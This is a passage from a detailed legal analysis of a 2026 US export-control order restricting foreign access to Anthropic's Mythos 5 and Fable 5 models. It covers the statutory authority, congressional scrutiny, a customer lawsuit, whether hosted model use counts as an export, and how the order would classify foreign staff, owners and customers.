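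Commerce's best reply is that the order had to address diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could use Fable 5 through a front company in Singapore or a stolen account in Norway, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A licence requirement for China and Russia alone would have done little to stop this. The section covers diversion to these organisations "wherever located", and BIS needs to find only an unacceptable risk, not prove that a given customer is a spy. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk.

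This reply is fairly strong for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use. It is weaker for people whose identity Anthropic had already checked, such as its own employees and the partners it had selected for Mythos 5. Commerce gave no reason to think that each of them posed an unacceptable risk of diversion, and two weeks later it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and many partners, at least for Mythos 5. The reply also has no obvious limit. Foreign spies can pose as customers of almost any online service, so the same reasoning would let BIS require a licence for every foreign user of any software that might help spies.

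### The emerging-technology ground

Section 4817 of ECRA has no list of countries, which could help explain the order's worldwide reach. Congress wrote the section to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Paragraph (b)(1) requires the Commerce Secretary to set controls on such technologies, including interim ones "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An export control expert told Reuters that the letter to Anthropic was the first use of this power.

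Paragraph (b)(1) is difficult to rely on here because it applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", in the text reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw. Subsection (a) requires several departments to identify the technologies together, considering how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include public notice and comment. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when Lutnick sent the letter, and Commerce has not pointed to any such process that covered them.

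Commerce could answer that interim controls exist for emergencies and would be useless if officials had to collect comments first. That aim is sensible, but the law's wording does not support it well. Congress allowed interim controls on technology that officials had already identified, rather than technology they were still considering, which suggests that it meant the controls to fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing detailed rules for it. Commerce would do better to argue that an earlier identification of some broad category, such as advanced AI, already covered the two models, though it would then have to produce that identification.

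Section 4817 also contains lesser-known limits. When setting the level of control, the Secretary must consider the lists of countries that face US export restrictions and the technology's potential uses and users. A single requirement for every foreign person is hard to reconcile with that duty. The section also bars controls on anything protected by the Berman Amendment, a provision of sanctions law that shields "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress wrote that protection into the section of ECRA that Lutnick cited, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as a limit that the EAR lack. Anyone who persuaded a court that an AI model or its output is informational material could therefore use this limit against the order.

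Neither power fully supports the order. Section 744.22(b) clearly allows a letter to one company without public comment, but it is meant to keep items from the military intelligence services of particular countries. Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but only after a process that Commerce does not appear to have followed.

Enforcing 4E091 would not have kept foreign users from reaching the models over the internet, but Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have used 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS would have had to publish a description of the models that worried it, and other developers could then have checked their own models against that description.

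### What Kessler told Congress

On 14 July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, answered members' questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the agency's budget. Kessler's prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), covered penalties, staffing and tariffs but not Anthropic.

Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was necessary. That position fits section 744.22(b) better than section 4817, the other power that Lutnick cited. The text of section 744.22(b) mentions only BIS, whereas under section 4817 several departments identify the technology, and the Secretary sets the level of control in coordination with Defense, State and other agencies "as appropriate".

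Members also asked what had prompted the order. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

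That answer is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported praise for Fable 5's original safeguards. CAISI may have judged the safeguards strong but the model still too dangerous if they failed, or it may have changed its mind after more testing. Publishing even a summary of the evaluation would help explain the discrepancy.

Criticism at the hearing came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When asked whether the administration would issue public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier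 models, Kessler replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

### Letters from Congress

Four House members, two from each party, had put many of the same questions to Lutnick in writing on 18 June, while both models were still offline. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, asks him to confirm which legal powers he had used and whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817. It also asks for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. The members also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem voluntarily before sending the letter, and if so, how long. An answer to that question would do much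 to settle whether Sacks's account is right.

The members asked for a reply by 26 June. Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic that day, but no reply to the members appears to be public. Kessler's testimony in July covered a few of their questions, mainly the one about who had evaluated the models.

On 3 August five Democratic senators again asked Lutnick, along with five other senior officials, to explain the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, the legal powers behind them, and how a company could present evidence or appeal (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass from an ability that creates unacceptable risk. Their request suggests that, five weeks after the controls ended, members of Congress still did not know what standard Commerce had applied.

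### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The court might have forced Commerce to answer. Legion is American, but its developers include Canadians working from Canada, and its platform depended on Fable 5. The Next Web reported that Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic did not join the case and was publicly thanking the administration for working with it on a solution.

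Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing it while the case continued. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models were informational materials, which the government may not restrict.

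ECRA exempts BIS's export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, which was an obstacle to Legion's claim under that Act. Legion's better argument was probably that Commerce had done something ECRA does not allow at all, since courts have sometimes heard such claims even where Congress has ruled out ordinary review. To succeed, Legion would have had to win on the questions Commerce had left open, such as whether access to a model is an export and whether officials had properly identified the models under section 4817.

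The court never ruled on Legion's claims. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If Commerce lifts a future order within weeks, another customer's lawsuit may also lose its purpose before a judge can rule. Commerce can then send a similar letter without a court having decided whether the first one was lawful.

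## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

No judge has decided whether a foreign person who types a prompt into a model on an American server receives an export, because Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 depended on the answer being yes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick extended laws about transfers of technology to the "mere usage" of AI models. Companies that sell software over the internet had relied for years on official letters suggesting that such use is not an export.

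Lutnick did not set out Commerce's reasoning on this point, but the order needs an argument along these lines:

1. The model is technology that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control.
2. When a foreign person uses the model, the developer releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person is an export.

If all three claims are right, a developer that needs a licence for every export of a model also needs one before the model answers a foreign user. The claim about release is the weakest, but the other two also have problems.

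### Whether a model is technology

The EAR define technology as "information necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair of an item. A note in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) definitions lists forms that technology can take, including blueprints, formulae and "models". That word gives Commerce little support for treating AI models as technology, because it has been in the definition since at least 1996, as Mayer Brown points out, long before companies sold access to chatbots.

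BIS classified model weights as technology in January 2025, when it created entry 4E091. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models and not their weights. Mayer Brown says that if the letter controls the models themselves, this is the first time Commerce has treated an AI model as a controlled item. The distinction matters because weights are a file that someone can receive, while a running model is closer to a service.

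To meet the definition, the information must also be for some item. A turbine blueprint is technology because a manufacturer needs it to make the turbine. Commerce did not say which item requires Mythos 5 or Fable 5. It could answer that the weights are necessary to operate the AI system they belong to. That seems reasonable and would make the weights technology, but it would not show that a user of the system receives them.

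### What counts as a release

Under section 734.15 of the EAR, technology or source code is released only through an inspection that "reveals" it to a foreign person or through a spoken or written exchange of it. Either way, the person has to learn something about the technology itself. According to Harvard Law Review, a Fable 5 user sees a reply but never the weights, the architecture or the source code.

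BIS adopted this definition in June 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. According to the Harvard essay, BIS explained at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. It also explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. So a foreign engineer who has permission to open a controlled file but never opens it has not received its contents. An ordinary chatbot user has less access than that engineer, because the service offers no way to open the weights.

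A deemed export requires something controlled to reach the recipient. Commerce might point out that the definition covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology, which sounds broader than releasing it, but the EAR define a transfer as a shipment, transmission or release.

The claim that a release is an export also has a gap, because the deemed-export rule applies only to foreign persons inside the United States. For a user in Oslo, Commerce has to rely on the other main part of the definition of an export, an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", but the model stays in the country and only its reply is sent abroad.

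Commerce may have a better argument under a less obvious provision, section 734.19(b) in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Under it, a software key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorisation as the program itself. Commerce could say that the login or access code for a hosted model is such a key, and the provision does not expressly require the user to have a copy of the program. However, BIS seems to have had ordinary licence keys in mind, because the text refers to the "initial export" of the software together with its key. The provision also covers keys to software and hardware but not technology, so Commerce would have to treat the model as software, and BIS has said for years that using software in the cloud does not export it.

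### The opinions on cloud software

BIS took that position in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions about particular facts. They carried unusual weight because other agencies had said so little. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was then the only principal export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered companies that rent out computing power to customers who supply the data, without being able to see which applications the customers run. BIS replied that providing computing capacity is a service outside the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down two models for everyone because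 it could not check its customers' nationality.

The 2009 opinion had limits. Sending controlled software to the customer would still be an export, and unpublished manuals or technical advice would be subject to the EAR. Even if it exported nothing, an American provider would need a licence for a service it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

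The rules on services by Americans, in section 744.6, now also cover certain military-intelligence users and uses. Commerce therefore has some power to stop an American company from helping a foreign intelligence service, and it does not first have to show that using a model is an export. This power would have suited the concern in Lutnick's letter about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but it is a poor basis for restricting a Norwegian hospital's use of a model.

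The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with cloud companies' foreign IT staff, who might see controlled files that customers had stored. BIS reasoned that the cloud company was not the exporter of those files, so it made no deemed export if a foreign network administrator screened them. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a company can be a deemed exporter without being an ordinary exporter, simply by letting a foreign national see controlled technology. The BIS opinion did not address the liability of the customer who stored the files. It offers little help to an AI developer, because the developer's foreign engineers work with the company's own weights.

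The closest precedent for a hosted model is the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It concerned programs that customers use in full on a provider's server but never download. BIS found "no export of software", because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. BIS applied this finding even to foreign government users of certain restricted encryption software. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought the opinion completed the explanation of how companies could legally sell cloud services across borders without export authorisation.

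Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised this result, using the example of Adobe Photoshop, which foreign customers can use on an American server just as they would on a home computer. If a control is meant to deny someone an ability, it seems odd for it to depend so heavily on where the copy is. The objection is stronger for a model that finds software vulnerabilities. But objecting to BIS's rule does not show that the rule was different in June 2026.

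The 2014 opinion gives Commerce one possible argument for treating remote use of a model as an export. BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", and Commerce could argue that a model is technology and not software. BIS did not say what technology it had in mind, but the 2009 opinion suggests that it meant material sent along with the service, such as unpublished instructions. In any case, BIS based its conclusion on what the foreign user sends and gets back, and a chatbot user does not get the model back.

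The three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, and Mayer Brown says industry relies on them widely. The opinions do not bind BIS to the same answer for AI. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations, and none of the opinions covers a program that can write new attack code on request. BIS could reasonably announce a different rule for such programs, but making that change in a private letter that took effect within hours is much harder to defend.

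### Object code and published material

The EAR's deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, and this exclusion also bears on the argument. If the law lets a foreign person in California receive an entire program in that form, it would be strange if sending prompts to a program counted as receiving it.

The object code exclusion applies only inside the United States, so emailing object code to Brazil is still an export. The exclusion also does not extend to the rule on passwords and similar access information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) clarified that, under that rule, releasing software includes releasing object code. If weights are technology, as BIS decided in 2025, the exclusion does not apply to them directly and is useful only as a comparison.

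The other exclusion is for published material. It covers files on a public website and material available through a subscription open to any individual who wants one, as long as nothing restricts further dissemination. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion.

The exclusion is hard to apply to the weights, since Anthropic never made them public. It is more useful as a reply to the claim that using a model releases its technology. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5. If using it revealed its technology, then Anthropic had offered that technology to the general public and had arguably published it. If using it revealed nothing, there was no release. Commerce could answer that a service is not unrestricted when its provider turns away some customers or limits what the others may do with the answers. The argument also fails for Mythos 5, because Anthropic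 chose who could use that model.

### Copying a model through its answers

A user who never receives a model's weights may still copy some of its abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model has different weights but some of the same skills. Harvard Law Review predicts that Commerce will argue that, because of this risk, giving users access to a model amounts to release. Anthropic's statements would help Commerce, since the company has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

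The Harvard essay replies first that distillation is something a user might do, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Its second reply is that BIS does not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release of the source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The second reply is less persuasive, because BIS wrote an express exclusion for object code and has not written a similar one for an AI model's answers.

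A stronger reply is that, although a few prompts reveal almost nothing that would help to rebuild a model, a sustained distillation campaign collects millions of answers, which together arguably "reveal" technology to the laboratory running it. At most, this would support a licence requirement for large-scale extraction, or for customers the developer knows to be rivals, whereas Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person from the first prompt.

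### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's explanation of how to build or use a controlled item is itself technology, because it is information necessary for developing or using that item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the explanation. Working code for a cyberattack is the obvious example, given what worried officials about Fable 5.

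On this theory, most conversations are not exports of anything controlled. A poem or a holiday plan is not subject to the EAR because it falls outside the definition of technology. An answer that repeats published information is not subject to the EAR either. CustomsMobile's *General Technology and Software Notes* reproduces a further test for items on the Commerce Control List, which controls technology that is "required" for a listed item's development, production or use. A clear explanation of a common programming error might help an attacker without being required for any listed item. Commerce can partly avoid this test by sending an is-informed letter under section 744.22, which can cover unlisted items, but the answer must still be technology for some item.

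The theory fits the June order badly. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models, not on types of answer, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop or use. The models had not yet produced most of the answers. Commerce would have to defend the order as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers. As Rozenshtein says, that defence depends on whether the safeguards worked, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed about that.

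Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading of the order along the same lines, in which BIS was concerned with what these models could produce for an attacker and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. This is probably the most sympathetic account of what officials wanted, and it would leave most cloud software unaffected. But a control written on that basis would name the dangerous outputs, so a developer could try to block those outputs instead of blocking foreigners.

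### Four cases

The table compares the traditional reading, based on the advisory opinions, with the reading the June order depends on. It shows only what would count as an export or a similar transfer. The developer needs a licence only if a licence requirement applies at the time.

| Case | Traditional reading | Reading behind the June order |
|---|---|---|
| A user in Paris sends a prompt to a server in Virginia. | No export of the model | Export of the model to France |
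| A Brazilian engineer on a work visa opens the weights in California. | Probably a deemed export to Brazil | Deemed export to Brazil |
| A developer copies the weights to a data centre in Tokyo. | One export, to Japan; later prompts add nothing | An export to Japan, and then further controlled transfers when foreign users gain access |
| An answer to a user in Paris contains controlled technical data. | Possible export of the data, but not of the model | Export of the model, and possibly of the data |

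In the first case, only the prompt and the reply cross the Atlantic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If the Parisian used the model while visiting New York, both the prompt and the reply would stay in the United States. Commerce would then have to rely entirely on the deemed-export rule, and would therefore have to argue that using a model releases it.

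Commerce has a much stronger argument in the Brazilian engineer's case, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat weights as the natural thing to control. The engineer's lawyer could still argue that weights are more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. BIS evidently disagreed in January 2025, when it wrote a special provision allowing some companies to show weights to their foreign employees. The provision would have been unnecessary if showing them the weights could never be a deemed export. If the engineer only sends prompts to the model, the case is the same as the New York visitor's.

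Copying the weights to Tokyo is a transmission out of the United States, whether they are technology, source code or object code. It is less clear whether customers' use of the model there is a reexport, but BIS discussed a similar arrangement in 2014. It said that a company could export certain encryption software to a private operator abroad to set up a cloud storefront, and that foreign government customers could then use the software without causing a reexport. By that reasoning, a Vietnamese company could send prompts to the Tokyo server without causing a reexport of the weights. Letting a Korean engineer at the data centre inspect the weights could be a deemed reexport, which is the equivalent, outside the United States, of a deemed export, although the EAR exempt many regular employees.

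The fourth case is hard to settle on any reading of the rules. If the model works out an unpublished method for making a controlled part and sends it to the user in Paris, technology has left the United States even if the model has not. Under the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with rented computers. But that customer brought the data and chose the program, whereas here the developer's own model wrote the answer. The developer therefore has a weaker argument that it is not the exporter, but BIS has not said whether it is.

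If the answer concerned a weapon, the State Department's arms export rules might apply instead of the EAR. Those rules control "technical data" directly related to defence articles. According to Berkeley Lab, they exclude information in the public domain and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A developer may struggle to apply any of these tests in the seconds before the model replies, because it would need to know what the answer makes possible and whether someone has already published it.

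### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would make much of this argument unnecessary. It would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to reach a controlled item that is physically located elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

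The bill would simplify the first of the four cases. Commerce would have to show only that the user in Paris had gained access to the model through the internet, and no longer that the user had received it. The same would be true of a French visitor in New York using a server in Virginia. The bill would not affect an American in Paris, because the definition covers only foreign persons.

The bill would give Commerce the power to regulate remote access, but Commerce would still have to decide which items and users need a licence. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) overstates this when it says that the bill would prohibit foreign entities from obtaining remote access without a licence. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, including the risk they address and their possible effect on the economy, but would not need the committees'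 approval.

The House debated the bill on 12 January 2026, five months before the order to Anthropic. Members were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," said Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican (Congressional Record, 2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, also mentioned access to tools designed for offensive cyber operations, which is closer to the fear about Mythos 5. He told the House that remote access meant access by people from a few countries of concern, such as China and Russia, but the text the House passed uses the phrase "a foreign person" and lists no countries.

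Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have the power to regulate remote access, since the House would not have needed to vote to give it a power it had. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both make this point. The debate supports them, as Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, said that existing physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The drafting also supports them, because the bill would insert "or remote access" after "the release" in one passage of ECRA, which would be redundant if a release already included remote access.

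What House members believed in 2026 is useful but indirect evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and it should not decide the question. Legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about whether it already exists. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly cover" remote access, which leaves room for an implied power. The members were also talking mostly about chips, and renting a chip does not give anyone information about how to make one. Commerce can at least argue that a model's answers are different.

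The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a legislative tracking page. The bill then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows that it was still there in August 2026. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills will lapse if Congress passes neither before its current term ends in early January 2027.

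### What a court might decide

The existing text better supports the traditional reading for ordinary use of a hosted model, but Commerce has not accepted that. Lutnick's second letter, which Reddie quotes, relaxed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 "including deemed exports and reexports". This wording implies that access by the listed organisations' foreign employees could have needed a licence. When Commerce later ended the requirement, it did not withdraw its claim that it could impose one.

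A future court case might not settle the matter either. A judge could strike down a similar order because it covered too many countries, or because officials had skipped a step that ECRA requires, without deciding what "release" means. A judge could also treat users abroad differently from foreign persons in the United States, since different parts of the definition apply to them. Courts would probably need a separate case about a particular answer to establish when a developer becomes the exporter of what its model writes.

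Until then, a developer that receives such a letter can either cut off its foreign users at once or keep serving them and risk criminal penalties under a reading of the law that no court has tested.

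## Foreign staff, foreign owners and foreign customers

To cut off only its foreign users, a developer has to know which users are foreign. Export law has four tests for this, based on a person's nationality or residence, a company's place of incorporation, the location of its headquarters or ultimate parent, and the share of it that restricted parties own. A firm with foreign owners, a foreign parent, foreign offices or foreign staff can be American by one test and foreign by another.

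### Four tests

Nationality matters most for deemed exports, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assigns to the country of a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. Under the BIS *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian engineer who has become a permanent resident of the UK counts as British, even on a work trip to Germany or the United States. If the country is unclear, BIS looks at the person's family, professional and financial ties. The State Department's arms export rules are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

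An employer normally needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. Companies therefore usually do not have to apply for licences for their Canadian or German staff.

Under the ECRA definition that CustomsMobile reproduces, a company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. The definition does not mention the company's owners.

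The headquarters test applies to the parent company at the top of a group, rather than the company that signs the contract. BIS used it in the January 2025 rule on weights and uses it in the November 2026 rule on chips. Under the chip rule, having an American parent can also help a customer in Singapore avoid a licence requirement.

The ownership test is narrower because it counts only owners on certain government lists. A Singapore firm owned by a Chinese retailer that is on none of these lists is Chinese under the headquarters test, but the ownership test does not affect it.

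### The 50 percent rule

In September 2025, BIS applied an ownership test to its own lists, modelled on a long-standing Treasury Department rule for sanctions. Exporters call it the Affiliates Rule or the 50 percent rule. Before that, a listing did not automatically apply to a legally separate subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own 50% or more, individually or together, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). If one listed company held 30% of a Singapore firm and another held 25%, the restrictions applied to that firm.

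The Affiliates Rule counted ownership by parties on three lists: the Entity List, BIS's Military End-User List, and the Treasury's list of persons sanctioned under certain programmes (Fenwick's *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025)). It also counted indirect ownership, so a listed company could not escape the rule by placing an unlisted holding company between itself and a subsidiary.

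The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks. In November 2025 BIS suspended it for all countries for one year, as part of a trade agreement with China. In exchange, China suspended the worldwide export controls on rare earths that it had announced in October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule has no effect, and exporters can treat unlisted affiliates as they did before September 2025. The bureau has not repealed the rule, so it will return in January unless the bureau acts again.

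China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also presents the BIS extension as part of the US-China trade truce. So whether the rule returns probably depends more on trade talks than on new evidence about diversion.

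The rule matters to an AI developer mainly when the developer sends someone a copy of a model's weights. A developer generally needs a licence to send unpublished weights to a company on the Entity List. If the rule returns, the developer will also need one to send them to a Malaysian firm that the listed company half owns. It is unclear whether the rule would affect the Malaysian firm's use of a hosted model, because BIS has not publicly withdrawn its older opinions that such use is not an export.

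### Limits that laboratories set themselves

A developer can also turn customers away without a government order. Anthropic's terms already barred use in China and some other places, and in September 2025 it announced a broader restriction. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes companies controlled through their ownership from such places, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

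Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It argued that the law in places like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if the people running them object. It also worried that companies from restricted regions would use its models to train their own.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, no major US AI company had made such a change before. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, but RTÉ reported that some people there reach ChatGPT or Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

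Anthropic's ownership bar and the 50 percent rule are similar but exclude different companies. Anthropic counts any corporate owner headquartered in an unsupported region, whether or not a government has listed it. BIS would count only listed owners, but its threshold is half or more, while Anthropic's is more than half. A fifty-fifty joint venture with a listed Chinese company would therefore meet only the BIS threshold, although Anthropic could still exclude it under its broader wording about control.

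Applying an ownership rule requires finding out who owns the customer, which can be difficult when a group holds its stake through several private companies in different countries. Anthropic's ownership bar applies to organisations, not individuals, so it does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris.

### Five cases

The table shows how the tests apply to a customer or employee who uses a hosted model. The "usual rules" column holds if such use is not an export and no sanctions or other special restrictions apply. The next column shows when Anthropic needed a licence under the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026. In practice, everyone in the table lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because Anthropic turned the models off for all users.

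| Case | Usual rules | Letter of 12 June | Anthropic's ownership bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US company with Canadian developers in Canada | No licence | Licence for the Canadians | Not excluded |
| A US-incorporated subsidiary of a Chinese group | No licence | No licence for the company itself; licence for its foreign staff | Excluded if majority-owned |
| The New York branch of a London bank | No licence | Unclear for the branch; licence for its foreign staff | Not excluded |
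| A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent | No licence | Licence | Excluded if majority-owned |
| A laboratory's own researcher on a work visa | No licence | Licence | Not relevant |

Legion LegalTech, the San Jose company that sued over the order, is incorporated in the United States, but its Canadian developers are foreign persons. Legion told the court that it could not recover what it lost while Fable 5 was unavailable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

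The letter restricted exports by territory as well as by citizenship, as Harvard Law Review points out. Moving a developer from Canada to San Jose would have avoided the restrictions if the developer had a green card, but not if they had only a work visa. A green card holder who stayed in Canada would still have been covered. On Commerce's reading, even an American employee who logged in from Toronto would have been receiving an export to Canada.

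The Chinese group's American subsidiary is not a foreign person, and its American staff could have used the models in the United States without a licence, while a hospital in Norway could not have used them without one. This is an odd result, because Commerce justified the order by the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China and other countries. Anthropic would still have needed a licence if it knew that the subsidiary was passing the models to Chinese military intelligence. Otherwise, only Anthropic's own terms barred the subsidiary from using the models.

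The London bank's New York branch is harder to classify. A branch is normally part of the same legal entity as its head office, and that entity is British. But the ECRA definition excludes entities "organized to do business" in the United States, and the bank could argue that its licensed New York branch meets that description. A cautious developer would treat the branch as foreign until BIS said otherwise. If the bank's argument succeeded, its American staff in New York could use the models without a licence, but a British manager there on a work visa would still need one.

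The Singapore firm needed a licence under the June letter because it was foreign, regardless of its Chinese parent. A Singapore firm with a Singaporean parent needed one too. The chip rule is almost the reverse, since the location of the ultimate parent can decide whether a data centre's customer triggers a licence requirement.

A laboratory that lets a German researcher on a work visa study the weights directly is probably making a deemed export to Germany, but it doesn't ordinarily need a licence now that BIS has repealed its control on weights. Under the June letter, the licence requirement didn't depend on the researcher's country, so it was the same for German and Chinese researchers. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the letter, a company might need licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain its AI systems, whether they work in the United States or abroad.

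Export law does not stop a laboratory from hiring foreign nationals. BIS says in its FAQs that the regulations do not "regulate employment matters", only the technology that an employee receives. An employee's ties to an organisation can matter as well as nationality. If a visiting researcher is on sabbatical from an Indian organisation on the Entity List, BIS treats a release to the researcher as a release to that organisation, and requires a licence even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one. If the researcher has left the organisation for good, the ordinary rules for India apply.

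### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Anthropic had rules about where its customers were and who owned them, but to cut off only foreign persons it also had to establish each user's nationality within about 90 minutes. An email address or payment card reveals little about citizenship. An internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from, so it can't distinguish a French tourist in New York from an American there.

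Even a foreign passport would not have proved that a user was a foreign person, because someone with a Brazilian passport who also has a green card or asylum in the United States is not one. Anthropic would have had to check immigration status too, for a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Many of those people had no direct relationship with Anthropic and reached its models through their employers or through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A large business customer may have staff in dozens of countries. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, plans to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic. In such cases the employer would have to do the checking, and Anthropic would have to rely on the employer's answer.

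Reddie mentions that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made the order's effects more visible, since Americans lost access too. But the practical explanation is convincing for the first night, when a mistake could have brought criminal penalties. It is less complete for the following two weeks, when Anthropic might have been able to restore access for some American customers whose staff lists it could check. The company did take at least one step towards screening. According to HSF Kramer (2026), it changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply.

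### What a narrower cut-off would need

The most direct measure is to require each user to upload an identity document before using the model. This is the only realistic way to establish the nationality of members of the public. But it is slow and drives away users who do not want to give an AI company their immigration papers. The company then has to protect a large store of sensitive documents. A spy could still use a forged document or borrow the account of an American who had passed the check.

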